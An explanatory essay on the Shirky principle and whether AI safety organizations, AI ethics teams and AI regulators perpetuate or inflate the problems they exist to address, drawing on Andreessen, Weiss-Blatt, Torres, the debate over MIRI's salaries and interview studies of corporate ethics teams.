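# The Shirky principle and the charge that AI safety institutions perpetuate their problem

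## What Shirky and Kelly said, and what the principle can mean

The Shirky principle is the maxim that "institutions will try to preserve the problem to which they are the solution". It comes from a March 2010 talk by Clay Shirky, a New York University teacher who writes about the social effects of the internet. The technology writer Kevin Kelly named it a few weeks later. People cite it when a charity, agency or company never seems to solve the problem it exists to deal with. Applied to a particular body, it becomes a self-perpetuation charge, the claim that the body keeps alive, enlarges or exaggerates the problem that justifies its existence.

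Critics now bring that charge, mostly without mentioning Shirky, against three kinds of AI institution. An AI safety organization studies, tests for or campaigns against serious harm from advanced AI, and may be a charity, a team inside a company or a state institute. An AI ethics body is a team, board or institute that works on harms such as bias, surveillance and unfair decisions. An AI regulator is a public authority that writes or enforces rules for the people who build and use AI. Whether the charge fits any of them depends on what it means, and Shirky and Kelly made slightly different claims.

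### The talk and the tweet

Shirky spoke on 14 March 2010 at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas, with a large technology programme. Rhizome's *Frameworks, Crowdfunding, Cassandra and Undocumented Wind Instruments* (2010) gives the talk's title as "Monkeys with Internet Access" and its theme as sharing. In its summary, people share goods reluctantly, services more easily and information almost always, so the music industry got into trouble once its goods turned into information. Nicholson's *Humans Want to Share Information* reported much the same argument the day after the talk. Institutions were not the main subject, and neither report mentions the line later named after Shirky.

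The line spread because Jay Rosen, who teaches journalism at the same university, tweeted it that morning as Shirky's "big idea" and added that it applied to the press. Popik, in *Institutions will try to preserve the problem to which they are the solution*, reproduces the tweet next to a same-day report by Liz Gannes of the technology site GigaOM. Gannes thought Rosen's tweet was the most repeated of the session but was not sure it captured the main point. Five days later, Coddington (2010), in *This Week in Review*, listed the line among Shirky's soundbites.

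Shirky did give an example of the principle. HuffPost's *A Look at Abundance* records that the talk covered PickupPal, a Canadian website that matched drivers with passengers going the same way. Shirky told the story at greater length in *Cognitive Surplus*, in a passage that Effectiviology's *The Shirky Principle* reprints. In May 2008 Trentway-Wagar, an Ontario bus company, asked the province's transport board to shut PickupPal down. The law allowed carpooling only between home and work, inside municipal limits, with the same driver each day and with payment for petrol no more than once a week. PickupPal matched people too effectively to qualify as a carpool. The board agreed with the bus company and ordered the site to stop operating in Ontario. An online petition and a run of T-shirts followed, and within weeks the legislature changed the law to make PickupPal legal again.

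Shirky concluded from this that an organization that commits to managing a problem also commits to preserving it, because the organization exists only as long as society needs the problem managed. The case supports a narrower claim. Trentway-Wagar wanted carpooling to stay inconvenient, but any firm with a cheaper rival has that motive, whether or not anyone sees the firm as the solution to a social problem. Its attempt to keep carpooling inconvenient also collapsed as soon as the public noticed.

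### Kelly's version

Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, opened his post *The Shirky Principle*, published on the blog The Technium by 2 April, with the remark. He admired the line for having the clarity of the Peter Principle, the rule that organizations promote people until they reach a job they cannot do and then leave them there. He restated it as the claim that complex solutions, such as a company or an industry, can become so dedicated to their problem "that often they inadvertently perpetuate the problem".

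Shirky said that institutions "try" to preserve the problem they solve, while Kelly said that they often do so by accident. The difference is large because Shirky's wording describes a motive and Kelly's describes a side effect. Readers almost immediately differed in which version they quoted. Thousand Nations' *The Collapse of Business Models And The Decline of Nations* (2010) gave Shirky's wording on 6 April, and Smart People I Know's *Kevin Kelly on principles* (2010) gave Kelly's the next day. Further down his post, Kelly also wrote that every entity tends to prolong the problem it is solving, without mentioning intentions. Effectiviology compares the three versions and reasonably objects to the word "every".

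Kelly's own example is the trade union. He says unions began as a brilliant answer to managers who exploited workers. As capital grew more complex, so did unions, until they needed management to exist and companies felt they needed management to offset the unions. In his account, the two became one system, and unions now perpetuate the management they arose to fight. Kelly gives no evidence for this, and it doesn't explain why companies without unions also have managers. At most, the example shows that unions and management have each organized themselves around the other.

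Kelly then turned to Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma*, which studies how established companies lose to newcomers. Christensen found that disruptive technologies nearly always start at the edge of an industry, as little more than toys. The big car makers had no reason to fear Honda when it was putting motors on bicycles, and offset printing companies could ignore the dot matrix printer until later versions were doing commercial print runs. Kelly argued that many problems also start out marginal, and that established industries overlook them because they prefer established problems. This is a claim about which problems industries notice, not about how long problems last. An industry that keeps working on an old problem may be wasting its effort without prolonging the problem.

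That explains Kelly's rather unexpected conclusion. He writes that problem and solution form a single unit, like yin and yang, so progress sometimes means letting go of a problem and asking which marginal one might matter more later. He does not call for abolishing the institutions or exposing them.

Kelly also pointed to a recent essay by Shirky, *The Collapse of Complex Business Models* (2010), as a source of a similar idea. The essay borrows from Joseph Tainter's work on the fall of ancient societies. gravity7sxd's *Is Clay Shirky on complexity too simplistic?* (2010) quotes a passage in which societies under stress fail to simplify themselves "because they can't", not because they don't want to. Within a few weeks, then, Shirky had described both institutions that try to keep things as they are and institutions that are unable to change. Slee (2010), in *Wikibollocks*, dismissed the essay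 as a set of entertaining anecdotes in search of a theme. The same criticism could apply to the maxim, since its support in the first year consisted of an example about a bus company and a paragraph about unions.

### Four things the maxim can mean

People who use the maxim, or a similar argument, may mean any of four claims. Different evidence would refute each one, and only two, deliberate sabotage and unintended entrenchment, involve preserving the problem itself.

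*Deliberate sabotage* means that an institution knowingly blocks a solution because the solution would make the institution unnecessary. The bus company came close to this, as do the tax-filing firms in Effectiviology's example, which lobby governments not to offer a free and easy way to file. An accuser has to point to an act of obstruction and some sign that the people responsible knew what they were obstructing. The accusation fails if the institution adopts a workable solution that would shrink it, or helps someone else adopt it.

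*Unintended entrenchment* occurs when people do their jobs in good faith but the problem lasts longer than it would have without them. In *Ironies of Social Control*, the sociologist Gary Marx collects examples from policing and related work, and calls the pattern escalation. Some cities, for example, sent youth workers out to street gangs to reduce delinquency. According to research that Marx cites, some of these programmes may have increased it, because the attention made the gangs more cohesive and attracted recruits. If the problem shrinks at least as fast where the body is active as in similar places where it is not, there is no entrenchment. Such comparisons are hard to find, and they are impossible when the problem is worldwide and there is no similar place to compare, so the claim is hard to settle.

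*Threat inflation* means describing a danger as greater than the evidence supports, knowingly or not. It increases the public's fear and perhaps the institution's budget, but not the danger itself. One could refute the charge by showing that the institution's estimates agree with those of informed people who gain nothing from alarm, or that later events confirmed them. An institution can exaggerate a threat and still do good work against it, so proving exaggeration doesn't prove that anyone obstructed a solution.

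*Goal succession* occurs when an organization adopts a new purpose after achieving or abandoning its old one, as the American polio foundation did once there was a vaccine. If the old problem is gone, the organization did not preserve it, so the case counts against Shirky's wording, although critics like to cite it in support. It fits a different claim, that organizations tend to outlast their original purpose. That claim would be false if they normally closed or shrank when their work was done, and studies of how long government agencies last bear on whether they do.

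This kind of survival can also happen without anyone planning it. Econlib's *Activism and Institutional Gresham's Law* imagines two activist groups whose shared cause is nearly won. One group admits this and scales down, while the other puts its own growth first and carries on. After enough rounds, most of the surviving groups are of the second kind, even if nobody in any of them ever changed their mind. This is a thought experiment without figures, but it shows that the people in a field of self-perpetuating organizations need not be cynics.

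### Rats, heroin and what the payer counts

The best-known example of people making more of what they were supposed to remove comes from Hanoi in 1902, during the third global plague pandemic (*The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, Made in China Journal). The French colonial government already employed professional rat killers, and it added a bounty of one cent for each rat tail the public handed in. It asked only for tails because whole carcasses would have overwhelmed the city's health staff. Thousands of tails arrived, but then officials began to notice live rats without tails. According to the historian Michael Vann, in an extract reprinted by Effectiviology, hunters were cutting off the tails and letting the rats go, perhaps to breed. Health inspectors later found people in the suburbs raising rats for the money.

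In Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, Vann calls this a story of "the supposedly powerless outsmarting the powerful". It fits the maxim only in part. The rat farmers bred rats deliberately, but the colonial government, the institution in the story, wanted fewer rats and got more of them at its own expense. Its mistake was to pay for tails, which were easy to count, when it wanted a city without rats.

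Police forces have made the same mistake with their own officers. Marx drew on published accounts and on seven years of interviews and observation in 18 American police departments. He describes how the Drug Enforcement Administration measured its success by arrests and kilos of heroin seized. In a 1973 case, two of its informants had instructions to arrange a large drug shipment to the United States. They recruited a seller in Asia and a buyer in America, neither of whom was to face prosecution. The plan was to seize the drugs and arrest the courier at the border. The agency thus created part of the problem it existed to fight. Marx offers such cases as examples and does not estimate how common they are.

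### Budgets and enforcers

Economists had a general theory of self-serving agencies well before 2010. According to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), welfare economists in the 1960s assumed that officials selflessly corrected market failures. In a 1968 article and a 1971 book, William Niskanen assumed instead that the head of a bureau seeks the largest possible budget.

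Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* that the mechanism depends on the legislature knowing what each level of service is worth to it, while only the bureau knows what each level costs. The bureau therefore looks for the largest output that costs no more than it is worth to the legislature, and exaggerates the cost of anything smaller.

For example, suppose an inspection team costs 8 million a year, and the legislature values one team at 11 million, two at 20 million, three at 27 million and four at 32 million. Two teams are the best buy, because they cost 16 million and leave a net benefit of 4 million. But if the bureau persuades the legislature that two teams would cost 20 million, they seem to offer no net benefit, and four teams for 32 million look no worse. If the legislature funds four, the bureau's budget doubles and the public loses the net benefit it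 would have had from two. Niskanen concluded in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* that most bureaus are too large and grow too fast.

People often cite Niskanen's theory alongside the Shirky principle, but it predicts something different. Niskanen's bureau supplies too much of the solution, and nothing in the model makes the problem last. The bureau doesn't exaggerate the threat either, because the legislature already knows what the service is worth and is deceived only about its cost. The theory predicts threat inflation only if we add the assumption that the bureau also controls what the legislature believes about the danger. That may well be true of a technical subject, but it needs its own evidence.

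The original model has not done especially well either. *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981) ran what it describes as the first direct empirical tests of the model, ten years after *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* was published. The model implies that demand for public services should look elastic, meaning that the quantity bought responds more than in proportion to price, and it also restricts how demand for public employees can behave. Existing research on government activity supported neither prediction. Niskanen had already revised the theory by then. Brown writes in *Niskanen* that the 1975 version shifts the emphasis to the discretionary budget, and that later political scientists set out to show that Congress does control its agencies.

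Sociologists approached the matter through what agencies say about themselves. Howard Becker's *Outsiders* (1963), a study of how societies come to treat some people as rule breakers, has a chapter on those who make and enforce the rules. Enforcers have to justify their jobs. According to djjr-courses' *Becker*, a set of teaching notes on the chapter, they do so by claiming both that the problem is nearly solved and that it is worse than ever. The first claim is meant to show that the money was well spent, and the second that more is needed.

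Both temptations are real, and they have opposite effects. In *An Introduction to the Danish and Brazilian editions of Outsiders*, Becker (2005) recalled that police very often "adjusted" crime figures to show the public, insurers and politicians that they were doing a good job, which is the reverse of threat inflation. J. Edgar Hoover, the long-time head of the FBI, did inflate threats. Marx cites a former agent who said that the bureau created public enemies to justify its role, and that Hoover followed each alarming leak with a soft-spoken request to Congress for money and staff. Marx also cites a 1962 estimate that roughly one American Communist Party member in five worked for the bureau.

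Becker's two claims are hard to use as an accusation, though, because a police force making honest progress against a growing kind of crime would make them too, and both would be true. Telling such a force apart from Hoover's bureau requires a measure of that crime from a source other than the police.

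## The charge against AI safety organizations, and their replies

Critics of AI safety organizations can't compare the warnings with the damage, because the catastrophe has not happened, so they argue from money and personal history. Some say that the staff need alarm to earn a living, others that a few rich donors pay for the warnings, and others that the people giving the warnings helped create the industry they warn about. Marc Andreessen makes the first argument in one essay, and Émile Torres makes the third in another. Neither essay mentions Shirky. Andreessen borrows from the economist Bruce Yandle, and Torres quotes Noam Chomsky.

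### Paid to be alarmed

Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, made the argument about pay in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of June 2023. He calls the public alarm about AI a moral panic and sorts the people behind it into "bootleggers and Baptists", Yandle's name for two groups that want the same law for different reasons. Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers gained customers from it. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually get what they want from such laws.

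In AI, the obvious bootleggers would be companies that seek regulatory capture through rules that keep out competitors. Andreessen also counts some of the apparent Baptists as bootleggers, saying that universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets pay them to attack AI. He writes that safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers "are paid to be doomers" and that readers should treat their statements accordingly.

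Andreessen's comparison of AI safety researchers to bootleggers is a stretch. A bootlegger profits from the ban itself, whereas a safety researcher's salary depends on a donor or employer continuing to worry about AI, and a strict law might end that worry as easily as prolong it. Andreessen is really accusing the researchers of threat inflation, so he needs to show that they exaggerate and that they do so because of their pay.

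He admits that impugning people's motives isn't enough, and he also argues that AI isn't alive, only mathematics and code, so it has no goals and cannot decide to kill anyone. But a chess program isn't alive either, and it still plays to win. Whether or not this argument is sound, the one about salaries doesn't strengthen it, because rejecting a claim on account of who gains from it is the genetic fallacy. A financial interest is a good reason to check someone's claims more carefully, but that applies equally to a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI.

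The argument also fits poorly with warnings from people who earn their living by building AI. In 2026, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian charity that campaigns against superintelligent AI, chief executives of AI companies and more than a thousand employees called for a possible slowdown of the industry. Andreessen had already explained such warnings by quoting John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. He described the wider movement as a cult. He therefore attributes outsiders' alarm to money, builders' alarm to vanity, and everyone else's to a cult. It is hard to see what would falsify this view, though in the same essay he complains that the doomers cannot say what would falsify theirs.

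Defenders of safety researchers usually point to opportunity cost. They argue that someone who could earn more by building AI has no financial reason to be frightened of it. This is a good reply for researchers who could earn more, and the argument over MIRI's salaries was largely about whether its staff could.

### A few donors

The second form of the charge concerns the people who fund these organizations. In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, a *Fortune* article, Roytburg (2025) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks relied on the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. She traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that encourages people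 to use evidence and reason to do the most good they can. These donors include Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was convicted of fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. She estimates that together they have spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI, by far the most of it through Moskovitz's organization, Open Philanthropy.

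The $1 billion covers efforts to study and reduce the risk, so it is not the budget of a publicity campaign. Roytburg notes that Open Philanthropy has supported technical research at AI companies. Sacks's evidence that the money changed public opinion is weak too. He cites polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in their press, politics and much else. A better test would compare American opinion before and after the donations, or compare the United States with similar countries where these donors spend little.

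Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave *Fortune* a better objection. He said that most people's fears about AI are about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the risks that worry the billionaires. If the donations had produced the distrust, one would expect more of it to be about extinction. He added that some wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it", and that the network is more fragmented than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest.

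Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said that technology has greatly improved human life, that AI offers huge benefits along with unprecedented risks, and that the organization supports nonpartisan work on managing them. This answers the suggestion that it is hostile to technology, but not Weiss-Blatt's complaint that the movement is "top down". She has a point, because agreement among a hundred groups with the same main funder is weaker evidence than it would be if they were funded independently.

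The complaint could also hold without a conspiracy. A donor who thinks AI may kill everyone will support groups that agree, and may not renew the grant of one that changes its mind. As in Econlib's thought experiment, selection alone could leave the surviving groups more alarmed than the evidence warrants, even if every researcher is sincere. Adelstein's point about fragmentation doesn't rebut this, because selection works without coordination. The best check is the opinion of informed people whom these donors don't pay, so surveys of AI researchers matter to the argument.

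Weiss-Blatt's other work weakens the claim that the money created the belief. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, she argues that the movement's leaders cared most about AI and other existential risks from the start and used global poverty to attract recruits. She quotes William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, who wrote in 2012 that existential risk dwarfs poverty as a cause. She also quotes Jonas Vollmer, who ran an effective altruist fundraising group, saying in 2018 that it was "much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". On her account, Open Philanthropy's 2016 decision to prioritize AI safety was not a change of mission, and therefore not goal succession.

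Donors who thought they were joining an anti-poverty movement may reasonably feel misled. But people who played down their main worry because it hurt recruitment were hardly exaggerating it for money. Weiss-Blatt also objects that safety groups test their messages on people of different parties, ages and education levels. Most campaigns do this, and it shows that they want to persuade people but doesn't show that their claims are false.

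Mollie Gleiberman's dissertation, which Techdirt quotes at length, makes a point that is harder to answer. Money for malaria nets goes to poor people in distant countries, while money for existential risk goes largely to members of the movement, including students at elite universities. The people who judge which cause matters most therefore often receive the money, which is a conflict of interest even if they came to their views honestly.

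### Helping to build what they fear

Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, complains instead in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) that the people most worried about AI have done more than anyone to speed it up. In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and the best-known advocate of the view that AI will kill everyone, helped found the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on advanced AI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010. Afterwards Hassabis asked Peter Thiel, another founder of the summit, for money to start DeepMind, and Thiel put in $1.85 million. Tallinn invested in DeepMind the following year. In 2021 he led the $124 million funding round that helped launch Anthropic, although he calls AI by far the biggest risk of the century. Elon Musk signed an open letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause, then announced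 a new AI company four months later.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Torres concedes that Altman was partly teasing. Torres compares the doomers to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then demands to be captain, and concludes that governments should stop listening to them.

The charge here is unintended entrenchment, or something worse, since these people may have helped create the problem as well as prolong it. Torres says they started the race "inadvertently". Proving the charge would require showing that AI would be less advanced, or safer, if they had stayed away. The record of their involvement is good evidence that, without them, DeepMind would have started later or with different backers. It is much weaker evidence for Torres's suggestion that there might be no race at all without the doomers, because other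 companies could have hired the same researchers and bought the same computers.

Torres also reports the builders' defence that someone will build this technology eventually, so it had better be people who take the danger seriously. This defence works only if they can remain more careful than their rivals while competing with them. Safety groups that never founded or funded an AI company have a simpler reply, which is that much of the charge doesn't apply to them. Even groups that helped create the danger may be right that it exists. A critic also can't simply combine Torres's argument with Andreessen's, because Torres's depends on the race being dangerous and Andreessen's depends on the fear of extinction being baseless.

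Some effective altruists now worry about money flowing from AI companies to the bodies that oversee them. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and some of that money, along with donations from employees, may go to groups that test or criticize Anthropic's models. Even without threatening critics, donors who share an employer, friends and a financial interest might prefer groups whose findings the company can tolerate, and groups that want binding limits on AI companies would then receive less money.

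This would also be unintended entrenchment, because weak oversight would let the danger last longer. But these groups would be under pressure to say too little about Anthropic's risks, which is the reverse of what Andreessen alleges. The worry is mostly a forecast. One proposed test is whether, within five years, money from Anthropic shares provides more than 40% of AI safety charities' funding while groups that call for binding limits grow more slowly than the rest. But Anthropic's employees disagree with one another, and governments now pay for some safety work, so the forecast could easily be wrong.

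### The argument over MIRI's salaries

The most detailed discussion of the argument about pay took place early in 2026 and began with an accusation against the other side. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) had criticized *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, for relying on parables and making no testable predictions. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate "all valuable work in the economy".

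After a reader reposted *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nick Laing commented on 28 January that its arguments were reasonable but hard to read in good faith, given the business of Mechanize's founders. Yarrow Bouchard replied that this logic "cuts both ways". MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and Bouchard argued that the money would probably stop if they announced that the risk of extinction was extremely low. Bouchard also thought that Yudkowsky's and Soares's skills would not transfer to other work, while Mechanize's founders could easily switch to safety research. Bouchard later explained that the comment was meant to show how easily anyone can make such accusations, not to accuse Yudkowsky or Soares.

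The pay figures are right. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a database page built from the charity's tax filings, lists these amounts, with contributions and expenses rounded.

| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Yudkowsky's pay | Soares's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.6 million | $7.7 million | $149,829 | $129,935 |
| 2021 | $25.8 million | $6.8 million | $166,490 | $129,916 |
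| 2022 | $1.6 million | $5.3 million | $188,233 | $166,575 |
| 2023 | $1.2 million | $6.9 million | $573,477 | $206,615 |
| 2024 | $0.6 million | $6.5 million | $599,970 | $236,614 |

MIRI's main work was technical research until about 2022, according to MIRI (2025), and it then turned to warning the public. Yudkowsky's pay tripled the next year, and a critic could argue that the two changes are connected. One commenter suggested that a donor had asked for the higher salary, but corrected himself when Yudkowsky described a separate gift, so the discussion never explained the rise. But MIRI had paid a similar amount before it changed its focus. Another employee, Edward Kmett, received $599,902 in 2021.

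Contributions also fell after the change. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) shows that it spent nearly $5 million more than it took in during 2024, drawing on money from earlier years. That doesn't prove that alarm fails to attract donors, because MIRI ran no fundraisers between 2019 and late 2025. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI then raised $3.4 million, including matching funds, against a target of $6 million. Together with further large gifts, this roughly tripled its reserves. Alarm did eventually bring in money, but several years after MIRI had committed itself to it.

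Thomas Kwa, who once worked at MIRI, made the opportunity-cost reply. He wrote that a researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team starts at $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in shares, and that METR, a charity that tests AI models, pays senior researchers up to $450,000. By that standard, Soares's pay is low and Yudkowsky is not obviously overpaid. However, both of Kwa's examples are safety jobs, so they show that MIRI's staff could earn as much elsewhere in AI safety, but not that they could earn as much outside the field.

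Soares has the better case, since he was a software engineer at Microsoft and Google before he joined MIRI and could presumably return to that work. The commenters could only guess what Yudkowsky could earn elsewhere. Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, who had reason to press the charge, thought Yudkowsky could earn $600,000 a year outside AI risk without much trouble, and called the claim that money shapes Yudkowsky's views "very weak".

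A commenter, David T, objected that both sides had lost their sense of proportion. Kwa had described himself as "basically an unproductive intern" on nearly Soares's salary, and very few charities can pay anyone that much. David T argued that opportunity cost justifies such pay only for people with a good chance of getting a comparable job at an AI company or a very senior one elsewhere, which not everyone at MIRI and similar organizations has. He did not think Yudkowsky was in it for profit, but he thought the work was indisputably profitable. In his view, the larger pay gap is between people with strong views about AI, on either side, and people with strong views about malaria or factory farming. This seems right, and it means that pay gives people much more reason to think AI is important than to think it is deadly.

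Kwa said that Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded. Barnett agreed that he stood to profit from his opinions far more than Yudkowsky did from his, but pointed to hundreds of comments and posts, going back to at least 2023, in which he had doubted the case for AI risk before he had any plan to start a company. Bouchard noted that Yudkowsky could make the same defence, since his main views date from about 2005, long before his large salary. Another commenter, Nick K., found this kind of evidence less convincing, arguing that people who deceive themselves will often make sacrifices to keep their story consistent. Barnett himself thought that friends and colleagues influence opinions far more than money does, which would make salaries a poor guide to bias on either side.

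Yudkowsky replied on 2 February that he had received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, not through MIRI, and understood that it was partly meant to leave him free to speak or change his mind. He added that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he decided that making AI safe might be a serious problem, and told the main funder, who had been paying for a rush to build AI. In the early 2020s he announced that technical safety research would not be finished in time and that MIRI would mostly turn to warning people. He wrote, "Should I need to pivot a third time ..."

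The first change put his funding at risk. The second meant admitting that MIRI's research programme was not going to succeed, which an organization determined to preserve its role would have avoided. But both changes made MIRI's position more alarming, so neither showed what its donors would do if it called the danger small. Kwa guessed that they might keep giving if Yudkowsky moved to a less drastic problem in AI safety, while Bouchard guessed that most of the donations would stop.

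## The charge against AI ethics bodies and regulators, and the replies

Andreessen's complaint about people who are paid to attack AI was aimed at ethicists as well as safety researchers. By this argument, the staff of an AI ethics body must keep finding bias, because an employer that believed its systems were fair would have no reason to pay them. Ethics teams inside companies also face the opposite charge, that they mainly serve to make harmful products look supervised. Critics who make this charge accuse the companies of ethics washing, which means faking or exaggerating a concern for fairness.

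### Inside the ethics teams

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, tested claims of ethics washing by interviewing people who work on AI ethics. Sanna Ali interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies with at least 6,000 employees. The other four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The researchers also spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars. They approached more than 150 people for interviews, and many refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who agreed may have had more complaints than those who refused, or may have risked less by talking.

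The interviewees mostly found product teams friendly but lacked authority over them. A former engineer, called Morgan in the study, said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. Ethics workers usually couldn't require a review, so they had to win over one team at a time. Teams often came to them when a model was already trained and the launch was close. At a company that academics had repeatedly criticized for racial bias in its algorithms, one director outside the ethics teams said that ethical problems rarely surfaced and that he had never needed to consult the fairness team.

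Companies judged their staff by revenue or user numbers, which put ethics workers at a further disadvantage. James, an intern, had to look for proof that his company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down, but he never saw any that strong. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganizing its teams. Another interviewee, Dave, had started his company's AI ethics work and left because he expected to end up as a whistleblower with no protection.

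These accounts don't fit the idea that ethicists keep their jobs by raising alarms. One interviewee very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Several described cases where the right answer was not to use AI for the feature, which would have ended the problem and their work on it. People who spoke up loudly thought they were putting their careers at risk. Company ethics workers who want to stay employed therefore have more reason to stay quiet than to exaggerate. The incentives may be different for ethicists at universities and charities, whom the study did not set out to examine.

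A suspicious reader could find signs in the interviews that ethics workers were protecting their jobs. When engineers asked what fairness score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, the ethics workers often had no clear answer, and without an agreed target the work can't be finished. But many interviewees wanted legal standards that would set one. Those standards would also have given them more power, so wanting them doesn't prove that the interviewees were selfless. The researchers also didn't check whether the biases that ethics workers reported were real, so the study can't show whether they inflated the threat.

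### Can a powerless team preserve a problem?

Ethics washing fits the interviews better, but Ali and colleagues think it is too simple. They prefer the sociologists' term "decoupling", which means that an organization's official policies have little connection with what its staff do or achieve. For example, a school principal can announce a teaching policy without controlling what happens in each classroom. Unlike ethics washing, decoupling doesn't require anyone to intend a deception. Kelly's version of the maxim differs from Shirky's in roughly the same way.

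The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their own company. If these teams were for show, they were meant to impress people outside the companies. But six replies from acquaintances are too few to prove much.

A few companies had given their ethics reviewers some power. In Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), Ali describes firms where each product team completes an impact assessment at the start. If the product is for a sensitive purpose, such as bail or sentencing, and might treat some groups unfairly, the ethics team stays involved until the end. Ali favours this system but worries that it could become a box-ticking exercise.

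Later research suggests that most companies have not followed them. Ruster's 2025 literature review, *Responsible AI Practices*, lists a lack of power to act among four common barriers to responsible AI. It cites a 2024 study of large global firms, which found that "extensive operationalization remains rare". The pattern is older than AI ethics. A study of the thousand largest American companies of 1994 found that most had adopted low-cost measures such as ethics codes, but varied widely in how far they put the codes into practice.

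A team that can't stop a product can hardly keep a problem going on its own, so deliberate sabotage is ruled out. But the team could prolong the problem unintentionally. If customers, journalists or legislators relax because a company has an ethics team, a harmful product may stay on sale longer. To show this, a critic would have to compare companies that have such teams with similar companies that don't, or find a law that failed because legislators trusted the companies to police themselves. Interviews with ethics workers can't supply that evidence. Even if a critic found it, most of the blame would belong to the executives who hired the team and gave it no authority.

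### Fear and the growth of agencies

Regulators have the authority that company ethics teams lack, and their critics worry about how they get it. The most persistent critic is Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, Thierer (2013) defined a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. He thought threat inflation was the most important rhetorical device in such panics. In his example, people argue that cyber-attacks will get more sophisticated until one is catastrophic, that we will be exposed to it unless we regulate soon, and that governments should therefore regulate comprehensively. He also cited two colleagues' warning about a growing "cyber-industrial complex".

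*How Fear Affects Policy*, a post on the blog Knowledge Problem that welcomed his paper, added that fear helps explain why regulation persists after technology has made it unsuitable. This is close to the Shirky principle, except that the rule survives even though the danger may be long gone.

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) applies the theory to AI. It distinguishes "Panic-as-a-Business", groups that want all resources devoted to preventing extinction, from "AI Panic Marketing", in which companies advertise their products' power by warning about it. The media amplify both, the public worries, and politicians feel pressure to act. In June 2023, for example, the British government chose Ian Hogarth to lead its new AI taskforce, two months after he had published a widely read column calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". A report that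 the US State Department commissioned for $250,000 recommended a new federal agency.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also point to the number of AI bills, which rose from over 90 in mid-2023 to nearly 600 in the states and nearly 100 in Congress by April 2024. The two counts come from different organizations and may not be comparable. The total is also weak evidence of which fear prompted the bills. As the same paper notes, lawmakers also act on more mundane risks, and Italy banned ChatGPT for a month in 2023 over privacy.

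In September 2026, Thierer wrote in City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety* that politicians were using the panic over AI to seek major new powers for government. He drew on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who warned that planners never know enough to direct a society. Thierer argued that "alignment", the effort to make AI systems follow human values, can become a pretext for political control. A day earlier, he and Nicholas Thielman had attacked a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. In R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), they noted that Sanders had also proposed taking a 50% public stake in the leading AI companies. They suggested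 that his real aim might be control, since a pause would shrink the profits he wanted to share.

That inference is weak, because two bills with conflicting aims may just be muddled. A government that owned half the industry would also lose money from a pause, so it would have a reason to downplay the danger.

The larger gap in the argument is that none of these examples shows an AI regulator feeding fear to protect its budget, as the charge of self-perpetuation requires. They show fear creating agencies or giving them powers, and in most of them the alarm came from people outside government. Niskanen's model doesn't fill this gap, because its bureau deceives the legislature about costs, not dangers. Thierer may be right that frightened legislators write bad laws, but that would be an objection to the legislators, and it would apply even if every regulator they appointed were honest.

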